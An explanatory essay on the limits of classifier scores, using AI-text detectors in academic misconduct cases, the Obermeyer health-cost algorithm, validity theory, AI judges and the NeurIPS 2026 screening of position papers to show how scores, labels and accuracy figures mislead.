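# Why a classifier's score cannot be taken at face value in high-stakes judgements

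## What a classifier's score is and why it counts as a model

A classifier is a rule or program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, loan applicants into likely and unlikely to repay, or essays into human-written and machine-written. Most classifiers compute a number for each case, called the score, before anyone decides what to do about the case. Officials, employers and teachers rely on scores for judgements that can deprive a person of a job or a degree. A score is the output of a model, which is a simplified stand-in for something its user cares about. It can be useful in general and still be wrong about a particular person.

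When a text detector (a classifier for telling machine-written prose from human prose) marks an essay "100% AI", a lecturer has to decide whether to accuse its author. Many teachers could face that decision. The Independent's *What happens when students are falsely accused of cheating using AI?* cites a Center for Democracy and Technology poll in which 43% of US teachers of grades six to twelve said they used AI detection tools in the 2024/25 school year. The same article describes a University of North Georgia student who had used the spell-checker Grammarly on a paper. After a detector flagged it, she received a zero and academic probation, went through a six-month misconduct process, and lost a scholarship because of her lower grade average.

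A case at Adelphi University in New York matches the example almost exactly. According to Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a professor ran a student's essay through the detection service Turnitin, which gave it an AI score of 100%. The university recorded a violation after a hearing, and the student lost his internal appeal. But Tan and Cheong report in *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* that two other detectors rated the same essay as entirely human-written. At least one of these very confident outputs was badly wrong, and the professor could not have known which from the 100% score.

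The student sued, and in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) he won. The judge found the university's decisions "without valid basis and devoid of reason", as quoted by Newsday, and ordered the university to clear his record. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had also found he did not use AI to cheat. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student* gives narrower grounds, that the university's actions lacked a rational basis and did not substantially comply with its own procedures. Those grounds concern whether the university had justified its decisions, not who wrote the essay.

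### From a question to an action

The lecturer starts with something like "did this student cheat by having a machine write the essay?" Cheating here is the construct, the thing the user wants to know about, and no instrument can read it off the page. The detector's builders therefore put a proxy in its place, something they can measure: roughly, how far the wording resembles text that language models produce. (How well a measurement captures its construct goes by the name of construct validity.)

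Next the builders collect examples and label each one, in this case as "machine" or "human". The classifier learns to reproduce these labels. Learning here means fitting a function, which is done by adjusting the numbers in a formula until its outputs match the labels as closely as the builders can manage.

The process is easy to see in an early machine, Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957, which Hardt and Recht (2021) describe in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. It read an image of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors and computed a weighted sum of their readings. If the sum was positive, the image went into one class, and otherwise into the other. Whenever the machine misclassified a training image, it corrected its weights slightly. Text detectors work on words and have far more weights, but they too get their weights from labelled examples, not from a definition of machine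 authorship.

The function can then score an essay it has never processed before. Someone has also chosen a threshold, and the classifier flags any essay that scores at or above it. A flag means that the classifier has assigned the essay to the class its user is looking for. A person acts only after the flag, for example by reading the essay more closely, talking to the student or opening a misconduct case.

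The best available threshold can still make many mistakes. Hardt and Recht illustrate this by predicting the sex of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings on the shell. They count the males and females at each number of rings and predict whichever sex is in the majority. The result is a threshold rule that predicts "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine. No rule that uses rings alone makes fewer errors on that population. The rule beats guessing, but it still makes many errors because male and female shells have much the same number of rings.

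The choice of threshold also depends on considerations outside the case. Hardt and Recht show that the threshold that minimises expected loss depends on how common each class is and how serious each kind of mistake is. A lecturer who wants a short list of essays to read twice and a panel that may expel someone should therefore use different thresholds, even if they use the same detector on the same essays.

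### Counting the errors

A detector either flags an essay or doesn't, and either decision can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The invented counts below are for a university that runs a detector on 10,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-written.

| | Machine-written | Human-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 99 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 9,801 (true negatives) |

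Three rates come out of this table, and most arguments about detectors turn on them.

- Sensitivity is the share of cases inside the class that the classifier flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of cases outside the class that it flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%.
- The base rate is the share of all examined cases that belong to the class: 100 of 10,000, also 1%.

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one column of the table, so computing them requires knowing who wrote each essay. The lecturer knows only the row, because the detector flagged the essay, and she wants to know the column. She can use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each column is, but that also requires the base rate, which the detector's report on a single essay does not include.

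### All models are wrong

A model is a representation whose makers leave things out on purpose. Hardt and Recht use the word for a probability distribution that stands in for a population, which they call "a sketch of a population that we use to make predictions". Their model of abalone keeps only seven numbers: three for how ring counts vary among males, three for females and one for the balance of the sexes. Leaving out the rest makes the model usable, since a forecaster who had to list every snail with its sex would have nothing left to predict. A text detector keeps the wording of an essay and leaves out the drafts, the meetings with a tutor and whatever the author remembers about writing it.

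The statistician George Box gave the standard account of what follows from such omissions. Rick Wicklin traces the wording in SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025). Box wrote twice in his 1976 paper "Science and Statistics" that all models are wrong, and drew a practical consequence each time. One is that elaboration cannot produce a correct model, so a scientist should look for an economical one. The other is that the scientist has to be "alert to what is importantly wrong", since every model is wrong somewhere. Box gave the example that nature contains no normal distribution or straight line, yet statisticians who assume both can often derive results that match the real world closely enough to use.

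The full aphorism came a little later, as a section heading in Box (1979), *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*. Box argued for it with the gas law PV = RT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas. The law is not exactly true of any real gas, but it is often a good approximation, and its form reflects a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box thought it pointless to ask whether such a model is true, because the answer is always no. He would ask instead, "Is the model illuminating and useful?"

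People sometimes quote the line to justify not worrying about a model's assumptions, which annoys the statistician Mark van der Laan. According to Amstat News (2015), he calls the line "complete nonsense" because statisticians have used it to defend models they know to be unrealistic. His counterexample is a spacecraft, where convenient simplifications would kill the astronauts.

The 1979 paper contains no such excuse, though he has a point about it. Most of the paper is about finding out where a model fails. Box wants the model builder to switch quickly from sponsor to critic and to examine the residuals, the gaps between the model's predictions and the data. Box also warns that some errors will slip past such checks. In one published analysis, the investigators did not account for the tendency of successive measurements to resemble each other, and their figures for the significance of the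 effects were about ten times too large.

Box even gives a formula for how much a false assumption matters:

e ≈ (β − β₀) × φ

Here β₀ is the value some feature of the world would have if the assumption held, β is its actual value, and φ is the rate at which the result changes as β moves. The error e in the result is φ multiplied by the difference between β and β₀. A departure from the assumption too slight to notice can therefore ruin an analysis when φ is large, while even a large departure does little damage when φ is small. In Box's example, data that stray from the usual bell curve hardly affect standard comparisons of averages but severely affect a common test for comparing variances.

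The same reasoning applies to the essay. Suppose the detector's builders assumed that people who write their own essays do so without help from software. A student who accepts a grammar checker's suggestions doesn't fit that assumption. Whether this matters depends on how many suggestions she accepted and how much such edits change the score, and a lecturer looking at "100% AI" knows neither.

Since all models are wrong, the useful question about any model is how wrong it is. MacTutor, the history of mathematics archive at the University of St Andrews, attributes a version of this question to Box: "how wrong do they have to be to not be useful". Wicklin could not find that sentence on the textbook page that several websites cite for it, but the 1979 paper does raise a similar question about how much a realistic deviation from the model will affect the procedure built on it. The answer depends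 on the use. A detector that misclassifies one human essay in a hundred may be good enough for deciding which essays to read twice, but unfit to settle a misconduct case on its own.

Alfred Korzybski made the same distinction between a representation and the thing it represents when he remarked in 1931 that a map is not the territory. A score of "100% AI" is part of the map, so it is distinct from the fact of who wrote the essay.

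### The score and the figure that rates the classifier

A metric is any number that stands for a quality of interest. For a classifier, this can be the score on a single case, such as "100% AI", or a rating of the classifier as a whole, such as "99% accurate". The two are easy to confuse because both are usually given as percentages. Both are also models, and the rating can mislead as badly as the score.

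Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier sorts correctly. For the detector in the table, it is (90 + 9,801) / 10,000, or 98.91%. A program that never flags an essay would miss all 100 machine-written essays, 90 of which the detector catches. Yet the program's accuracy would be slightly higher, at 99%, because it would be right about all 9,900 human-written essays.

These accuracy figures are correct, but accuracy gives every error the same weight and depends on the mix of cases. When only 1% of essays are machine-written, missing all of them lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. If half the essays were machine-written, the program that flags nobody would drop to 50%, while the detector, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate as before, would score 94.5%.

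More sophisticated ratings also leave out important information. Researchers often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which summarises in one number the trade-off between sensitivity and false positives across all thresholds. Hardt and Recht plot two classifiers with identical AUC. If the false-positive rate has to stay below 10%, one can reach a sensitivity of 80% and the other only 50%. They advise always treating AUC with suspicion and looking at the shape of the curve. A university worried about false accusations would care most about the low false-positive range, where these two classifiers differ.

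Every such rating also depends on a test and its assumptions. In the standard procedure Hardt and Recht describe, developers judge a classifier on fresh data from the same process that produced the training data. A published accuracy figure is therefore a model of how the classifier will perform elsewhere, and it is reliable only to the extent that the test essays resemble the ones a lecturer has to mark.

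### Evidence, with a weight that comes from elsewhere

A score is therefore evidence whose weight depends on facts it does not contain, such as what the labels meant, how often the detector errs on essays like the one being judged, and how common machine-written essays are among the students concerned. For example, two lecturers might each receive a score of "100% AI" for an essay. One set the essay in a supervised room without devices, while the other teaches an online course in which half the class has admitted to using a chatbot. They should not draw the same conclusion from the score, because machine-written essays are probably much more common in the online course.

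A classifier's score can still be useful evidence even though it cannot be taken at face value. The invented detector above flags machine-written essays at ninety times the rate at which it flags human ones, so a lecturer who ignored its flags would be discarding good evidence. Some vendors report far better figures. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How accurate are AI detectors in academic misconduct cases*, the company Pangram puts the false-positive rate of its latest detector at 0.0041%, or about one document in 24,000. That is the company's own number, but if it held even approximately for the essay in question, a flag should be taken very seriously. Pangram nevertheless tells educators not to treat a high score as automatic proof, and Turnitin says that its score should not be the sole basis for action against a student. Vendors have commercial reasons to add such warnings, but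 the warnings are right, because a vendor knows how its detector performed on its own tests and almost nothing about the student.

In the Adelphi ruling, the court faulted the university's grounds and procedure. That doesn't show that detectors don't work, and one disputed essay is too small a sample to measure how often a detector is wrong.

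## What the classifier was trained to detect and what its user wants to know

A text detector is trained on essays labelled "machine" or "human" to predict which kind a new essay is, while a lecturer wants to know whether a student cheated. The two questions overlap enough to make the detector useful, but their answers can differ. A student might have a chatbot polish her own argument in a course that permits it, or pay a classmate to write the essay without AI. In either case, the detector could classify the wording correctly, and a lecturer who took its output as a verdict on cheating would be wrong.

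Training labels differ from what the user wants to know because developers need thousands of labels and have to use the ones that exist. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) collects several cases. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department labelled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, which includes honest mistakes as well as lies. St George's Medical School wanted to identify promising applicants and used an algorithm trained on its own past admissions decisions, which learned to screen out women and racial minorities.

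### Measurement models and the parts of validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe the step from construct to label with a term from the quantitative social sciences. A measurement model is a statistical model that links something unobservable to things people can observe. Even a person's height needs a simple one:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

Here h is the true height, ĥₙ is the nth reading from a ruler and εₙ is the error in that reading. The mean of many readings approaches h if the errors average out to zero, but that assumption can fail. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites which found that both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. Averaging thousands of those self-reports would still leave an error, and its size would depend on sex.

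Socioeconomic status cannot be measured directly. The simplest model sets a person's status equal to their income and treats the recorded income as exact. Both assumptions need defending. Jacobs and Wallach criticize computer scientists for often failing to defend such assumptions and talking as if the proxy were the construct. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) find the same habit among researchers who measure social concepts from text. A researcher might represent two documents as lists of numbers, compute the distance between the lists and call it "novelty", although a large distance can also come from a change of topic or jargon.

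Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is always a matter of degree, and they divide it into seven aspects, of which five bear most directly on scores:

- Content validity is the extent to which the measurement covers all of the construct and nothing else. Income falls short as a measure of socioeconomic status, since it would rank a wealthy artist with low earnings too low.
- Convergent validity is agreement with other, already validated measurements of the same construct. The schoolteacher Sarah Wysocki got a low score from a model of teacher effectiveness despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents, which counts against the model.
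- Discriminant validity means that the measurement doesn't pick up some other construct by accident. A measure of socioeconomic status that matched gender perfectly would probably be measuring gender.
- Predictive validity is the ability to predict related facts that played no part in building the measurement. Taller people tend to weigh more, so height readings that bore no relation to weight would be suspect.
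- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measurement. Britain's Universal Credit system added up the wages paid in over a rolling month, so a worker whose two monthly pay cheques fell inside one period appeared to earn double and could lose benefits.

Convergent validity, the agreement between a score and other measures of the same thing, is easy to misuse because those measures can share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS, a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, would probably agree well with other scores that also count arrests instead of crimes. Two detectors trained on "machine" and "human" labels can likewise agree about an essay, but their agreement is evidence about its wording, not about whether the student broke a rule.

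Jacobs and Wallach credit the psychologist Samuel Messick with introducing consequential validity. Messick also held that validity belongs to the inference someone draws from a score, not to the instrument itself. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that grade text, describes this as the modern treatment of validity. On this view, anyone who calls a detector valid has to say which inference it is valid for. A score of "100% AI" might be good support for the claim that a language model produced much of the wording, weaker support for the claim that the student cheated, and weaker still for the claim that she deserves to lose her place.

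### Health-care cost in place of health need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented the classic case of a misleading label in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

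The hospitals wanted to know which patients would benefit most. Nobody can observe that in advance, so health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care instead of the need for it. Cost seemed a reasonable choice because sick people tend to cost more, insurers already have the figures, and cost appeared to be an effective proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy.

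Obermeyer and colleagues had both the algorithm's scores and the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs, a combination outsiders rarely get. Their main sample came from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 and contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

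If a score measures need equally well in both groups, then Black and white patients with the same score should be equally ill on average. In symbols:

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

Y is a measure of health, R is the score, W and B stand for the white and Black patients, and E is the average. The equation did not hold. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. A count of conditions is only a proxy for need, but Black patients' medical records also contained more signs of uncontrolled illness than those of white patients with the same score.

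Across the whole sample, Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions, 58% more than the white patients' 1.20. Yet their care cost only 12% more, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. They made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal access to care, which leads the health system to spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. An algorithm that predicts spending well will reproduce that difference, and the Black patients' average score was only two percentiles higher than the white patients'.

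The researchers ran a simulation to measure the effect on enrolment. They replaced patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the marginal patient was equally healthy in both groups, according to the summary in NIHCM's *Research Insights*. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also took the finding to the manufacturer, which confirmed it on national data from more than 3.5 million patients. The two teams then tried a new label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this removed more than 80% of the bias on one measure, which is strong evidence that the label caused most of the problem. The result is also encouraging, because a developer can replace a label much more easily than a hospital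 can remove inequality from its records.

### Right about the wording, silent about the misconduct

In the hospital case, nobody wanted to know about cost for its own sake. Text detectors are harder to judge because a lecturer does care whether a machine wrote the words, but only as part of a larger question. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the parts of that question.

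The study used 642 published English abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half (306) dated from 2013 to 2015, before language models were in general use, and the other 336 from 2023 to 2025. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced three more versions of each abstract. It refined the original without seeing the article, refined the original with the full article to hand, and wrote a new abstract from the article alone. Two commercial detectors, Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, then scored all four versions, and a score of 0.50 or more counted as a flag. The table gives the share of texts that each detector flagged.

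| Version of the abstract | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Refined from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Refined with the article to hand | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| Written new from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

Neither detector produced any false positives on the older abstracts. This is impressive, although no errors in 306 attempts is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1%. Pangram was also very good at detecting a language model's involvement in the wording, separating the older originals from their lightly refined versions with an AUC of 0.98.

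Karr and colleagues describe two ways to read a flag on a refined abstract (the second row). If any text that has passed through a language model counts as AI text, Pangram's 64.4% is its sensitivity, and it missed the other 35.6%. If the researcher who did the work and wrote the original is still the author, and the model was only a polishing tool, then 64.4% is the share of honest authors who come under suspicion. The text, score and flag are the same on both readings, but whether the text should be labelled as AI depends on the institution's rules.

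A university that bans all generative AI can adopt the stricter reading. Many universities would rather allow help with clarity and forbid ghostwriting. To apply that rule, a lecturer needs to know what the student fed into the model, which edits the model made and who thought of the argument, and the score shows none of this. A flag on the work of someone like the Georgia student who had used Grammarly could therefore be accurate about her wording without settling whether she had committed misconduct.

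Moving the threshold doesn't help much. When Karr and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.6 on the recent abstracts, the share of refined versions that Pangram flagged fell only from 85.1% to 79.8%. Finer categories might help more. Both companies now advertise outputs that distinguish light assistance from full generation, but the experiment did not evaluate them because it reduced each result to one score and one cut-off. Even if a verdict of "lightly assisted" were perfectly reliable, someone would still have to decide whether the assistance was allowed.

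The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret, because nobody knows which of those authors used a language model and therefore which flags are false positives. The rates varied widely by field. Pangram flagged 26.6% of theology abstracts and 2.1% of chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues link high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, with correlations of roughly 0.3. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because neither detector flagged any of the 152 political science and theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which presumably used much the same vocabulary. Undisclosed AI use, or a recent change in how academics write, fits the figures better.

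The study's rates may not apply to undergraduate essays, because published abstracts are short, formal and written mostly by experienced academics. All the labels are also proxies, because the researchers assigned them according to how they had produced each text, and no panel ruled on any case. The researchers used only one rewriting model and did not check whether its versions kept the original meaning.

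The most important limit is the prompt. It asked the model to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to change at least something, so the model was free to rewrite whole sentences. The paper's own summary calls this a stand-in for assistance that complies with guidelines, but its appendix concedes that it is closer to light generative rewriting than to grammar correction. The figures of 38% to 80% therefore apply to a student who asks a chatbot to improve a paragraph. They say little about one who accepts a few corrected commas. (Karr and colleagues also found that software made for disguising machine-written text mostly defeated both detectors.)

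### Testing against the same label

A developer who ran the standard test, comparing the classifier's output with the labels of new cases, would have missed both problems. Suppose 100 benefit claims in a batch contain an inaccuracy and 30 of those are fraudulent. A classifier that flags exactly those 100 claims gets a perfect score, even though 70 of them came from honest people. The test doesn't reveal this because its labels, like those used in training, record whether a claim is inaccurate, not whether it is fraudulent.

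Checking whether a label captures what the user wants to know requires evidence from outside the label. Obermeyer and colleagues used medical records that had not been used to produce the cost figures. Coston proposes a more general method for cases where nobody can observe the construct itself. The analyst names one or more acceptable proxies for the construct and an outcome that the classifier should not predict, such as an applicant's race. The analyst then tests whether the classifier predicts the acceptable outcomes better than the unacceptable one.

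It works on a finished classifier, in three steps. The analyst first converts the scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome, by fitting an S-shaped curve on cases set aside for the purpose (a technique called Platt scaling). Next comes the loss for each case and outcome, a penalty that grows as the forecast gets further from what happened. Finally a statistical test compares the losses. The classifier passes if there is good evidence that

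E[L(unacceptable)] > E[L(acceptable)]

for every acceptable outcome, where L is the loss. With one acceptable outcome, the test looks at the difference between the two losses in each case. With several, it ranks the outcomes within each case from best to worst predicted, and checks whether the unacceptable one comes out worse than chance shuffling would make it.

The test starts from the assumption that the classifier predicts the unacceptable outcome at least as well as the acceptable ones, and the classifier passes only if there is enough evidence against that assumption. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, because it rules out only the one confusion the analyst thought to name, and the acceptable outcomes may still be poor proxies.

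Coston tries the method on data about law students. A simple model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year law school grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race, which it predicted better than any of the three acceptable outcomes for 91% of the students.

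That 91% is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data are recorded as white. Once converted to probabilities, even a score with no information would give every student a 93% chance of being white, which is a close forecast for nearly all of them. The same score could predict whether a student's grades are above the median no better than a coin toss. Much of the 91% probably comes from this imbalance, and converting the scores separately for each outcome doesn't remove it. The imbalance may also explain why a second model, trained specifically to hide race, failed too.

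The AUC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how common each class is. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for the first-year grades the model had been trained to predict. So the worry about this model seems justified, although the test as Coston applies it probably overstates the case.

### Changing the case and watching the verdict

Another way to find out what a classifier responds to is to edit a case and see whether the output moves. Chen and colleagues do this with AI judges, language models that grade or compare pieces of text. A valid judge has to satisfy two conditions. Its verdict should stay put when an edit changes only the surface, and it should move when an edit changes the substance. Chen and colleagues define a rate for each:

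S = Pr[verdict unchanged | the edit preserves the substance]

R = Pr[verdict changed | the edit changes the substance]

Researchers had studied the property that S measures for years, by checking whether judges favour longer answers or the answer that comes first. But a high S is easy to get. A judge that returns the same verdict on everything has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that reverses its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, but the average of S and R is 0.5 for each, the same as for a judge that tosses a coin. A stricter summary, such as the lower of the two rates, would correctly give both judges zero, but it would still hide whether a judge misses real differences or reports differences that don't exist, which the user needs to know.

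In the experiment, judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Edits to the substance widened a claim's scope or raised its strength. For example, the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin could be changed to cover all basins, or to say that the method substantially and consistently improves performance. Edits to the surface changed the tone, format or order of clauses. Three people independently decided whether each edit altered what the sentence claimed, so no AI system set the correct answers. After they removed unclear cases, 246 edits to the substance and 96 to the surface remained.

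Seven judges averaged 0.945 on S and 0.319 on R, so they rarely changed their verdicts after surface edits but missed about two thirds of the edits to the substance. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict after 98% of surface edits and changed it after 9% of substantive ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with an R of 0.561. All seven were small or inexpensive models and the experiment covered a single construct, so larger current models might do much better. Still, the gap between steadiness and sensitivity is too wide to infer one from the other.

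Chen and colleagues also suggest why the gap had gone unnoticed. They trained a simple program to predict which of two answers had been labelled better in four public datasets, using only surface features such as length and punctuation. It matched between 55% and 67% of the labels, where guessing would match 50%. In one of the datasets, RewardBench, the builders had tried to stop judges from scoring better by preferring long answers, but they overcorrected, and always choosing the shorter answer was right on 59.7% of pairs. Part of a judge's agreement with such labels can therefore come from surface features rather than the quality of the answers.

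The two rates also help explain the detector results. The detectors flagged none of the 2013–15 originals, so every flag on a rewritten version is a changed verdict. Suppose a university permits polishing but forbids ghostwriting. Refining the abstract alone then counts as a surface edit, provided it kept the author's meaning, and writing a new one from the article counts as a change of substance. Under that rule, Pangram has an S of 0.36 and an R of 0.97, while GPTZero has an S of 0.62 and an R of 0.84. Pangram is then the opposite of the AI judges, because it catches nearly all the ghostwriting but also reacts to most of the permitted polishing.

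At a university that forbids any AI rewriting, both kinds of edit change the substance, and Pangram's R is 0.64 for the light edits and 0.97 for the new abstracts. Its S under that rule is unknown because the experiment included no abstracts polished by a human editor.

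## What the number itself means

Users can misread the scale of a classifier's scores even when the classifier has learned from exactly the right labels. A score of "80%" often isn't a probability, even though it looks like one. The table lists four common meanings.

| Kind of number | What a value of 80 means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | About 80 of every 100 cases with this score belong to the class | A well-tested forecast of rain |
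| Rank | The case scored higher than about 80% of some comparison group | The percentile that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care |
| Similarity | Two items lie fairly close together on a scale the developer chose | A face-recognition program's comparison of two photographs |
| Share | 80% of the document falls in passages that the classifier flagged | A text detector's score for an essay |

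A score can be read directly as the chance that a case belongs to the class only if it is a probability. The 97th percentile of predicted cost is a patient's rank among other patients, not a 97% chance of any outcome. A similarity of 0.80 between two photographs is strong evidence of a match if photographs of two different people rarely score above 0.5, but almost no evidence if they often reach 0.85.

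One program can produce several kinds of score for the same document. A sample result in Pangram's developer documentation shows a document with an AI fraction of 0.70, a passage inside it with an "assistance score" of 0.85, and a confidence of "High" for the label on that passage. AI News Audit's *AI Detection Metrics Explained* lists several metrics for an article, including the highest score for any chunk, the average over all chunks and the estimated share of AI content. An article with one machine-written paragraph could have a very high maximum and a low average.

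It is not easy to find out what the 0.85 measures. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai et al., 2026), the company's description of an earlier version, defines the assistance score as the level of AI involvement, from 0 for none to 1 for fully generated text, which makes it an amount rather than a probability. That amount is based on similarity, because Pangram trained the score on how far AI editing had moved a text from its human original. But the paper also refers to an "AI likelihood" for each passage, so a careful reader could take the score as either an amount or a probability.

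In a later version, Pangram 4, the assistance score equals the probability that a passage is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted, according to company documentation quoted in eesel AI's *Pangram 4*. A score of 0.62 could therefore come from a 62% chance of generation and no chance of assistance, or from a 24% chance of generation and a 76% chance of assistance. The difference matters when a lecturer accuses a student of ghostwriting.

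A classifier's labels are no more fixed than its scores. The Decoder reports that Pangram called the boundaries between its four categories in version 3.0 "more of an art than a science". It also reports that paying users saw all four categories, while free users saw lightly assisted text labelled "Human" and moderately assisted text labelled "AI-generated". Two lecturers checking the same essay could therefore have seen different labels if only one had a paid account.

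### What "100%" meant at NeurIPS

The organisers of the position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, used Pangram to check whether authors had followed the rules on AI use. (A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting an experiment.) Authors could use AI in their research, but humans had to write the paper, with AI limited to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors also had to declare how they had used AI.

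The organisers gave several reasons for the rule. Machine-written text can be polished but stray from what its authors meant, and reviewers then have to check it. It also raises questions about who deserves credit. Some authors may verify every line a chatbot produces, but a reader can't tell them from authors who verify nothing. The organisers also thought declarations alone weren't enough, because too many papers appeared to break the rule.

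Pangram split each paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and gave each window a score, which the organisers describe as the probability that it contains AI-generated text. Pangram flagged windows that scored above 0.75, and a paper's score was the percentage of its windows that were flagged. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. The organisers warn that a score of 100% means only that AI was used substantively in many parts of the paper, not that it wrote all of the text.

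Suppose a paper has 20 windows. If a chatbot wrote ten whole windows and the author wrote the other ten, the paper scores 50%, provided the detector makes no mistakes. If the chatbot instead wrote half the words in every window, and that is enough to push each window above 0.75, the paper scores 100%, although the chatbot's share of the words is the same. The score also doesn't reflect how far each window is from the cut-off. A paper with all 20 windows at 0.76 scores 100%, and one with all 20 at 0.74 scores zero.

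The window scores may not even be probabilities. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's description of the model that NeurIPS used, lists an assistance score that counts as "AI" from 0.75 upwards and as "moderately AI-assisted" between 0.5 and 0.75. The matching cut-off suggests that the organisers had this score. If so, they were treating a measure of how much AI was involved as the probability that it was involved.

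The organisers found the 28.2% surprisingly high and looked at comparable papers. None of the 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held before ChatGPT's release, scored 50% or more. This is good evidence that academic argument does not by itself trigger the detector. In the previous year's position paper track, 8.2% of papers scored 100%, as did 2.1% in another NeurIPS track in 2026.

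The organisers also worried that large windows might exaggerate small amounts of AI use, so they tried windows of about 100 and 50 words. Ten papers they had generated entirely with ChatGPT scored an average of 100% with the default windows, 91% with the 100-word windows and 61.8% with the 50-word ones. These differences came from the settings alone. The organisers chose the 100-word windows as a compromise, which cut the proportion of real submissions scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%.

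For the last check, they took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and had a language model edit or rewrite it in a dozen ways. Pangram flagged none of the edits that the rule clearly allowed, such as proofreading, and flagged the clearly forbidden kinds. It also never flagged a passage in which the model had written 20% or less. By contrast, Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 64% of older abstracts after a chatbot had refined them. The prompts probably explain most of the difference, since Karr and colleagues let the chatbot rewrite freely. But with only ten passages, finding no flags is compatible with a true flag rate of up to about 26%.

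The organisers then combined the scores with other evidence about the authors.

| Decision | Paper's score | Further condition | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected | 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo-authored papers, or had another paper rejected | 79 |
| Rejected | 50% or more | The author denied using AI or made no declaration | 22 |
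| Asked for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

They rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review and, under standard circumstances, without appeal. For the other 123 (12.7%), authors had until June 15th to provide a version history that included a draft from before the AI edits and showed that those edits added no new substance. A history of drafts is much better evidence than another detector score because it helps show what the author did.

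The two groups total 301 papers, so they cannot all have come from the 273 that scored 100% at first. With the 100-word windows, only 2.16% of submissions, or about 21, scored 100%. If the organisers applied their thresholds to these stricter scores, at least 157 of the 178 rejected papers scored less than 100%.

It is easy to confuse the initial finding with the eventual decision. For example, *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes the rejected 18% as papers that Pangram had detected as "fully AI-generated".

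Her main argument doesn't depend on the slip. She divides authors into three types. Type A do their own thinking and much of their own writing, type B leave most of both to AI, and type C have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. Pangram almost never flags type A and almost always flags the other two, so the probability that a flagged paper comes from type B is roughly

P(B | flag) ≈ p_B / (p_B + p_C)

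where p_B and p_C are the shares of authors of each type. If 40% of authors are type B and 20% are type C, the answer is two thirds. Raise type C to 25%, at the expense of type A, and it falls to 62%. Jessica supposes that rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as passing an unacceptable one, in which case rejection pays only above two thirds. A nearly perfect detector of machine wording would then be just about good enough, or not quite, depending on numbers that nobody has measured.

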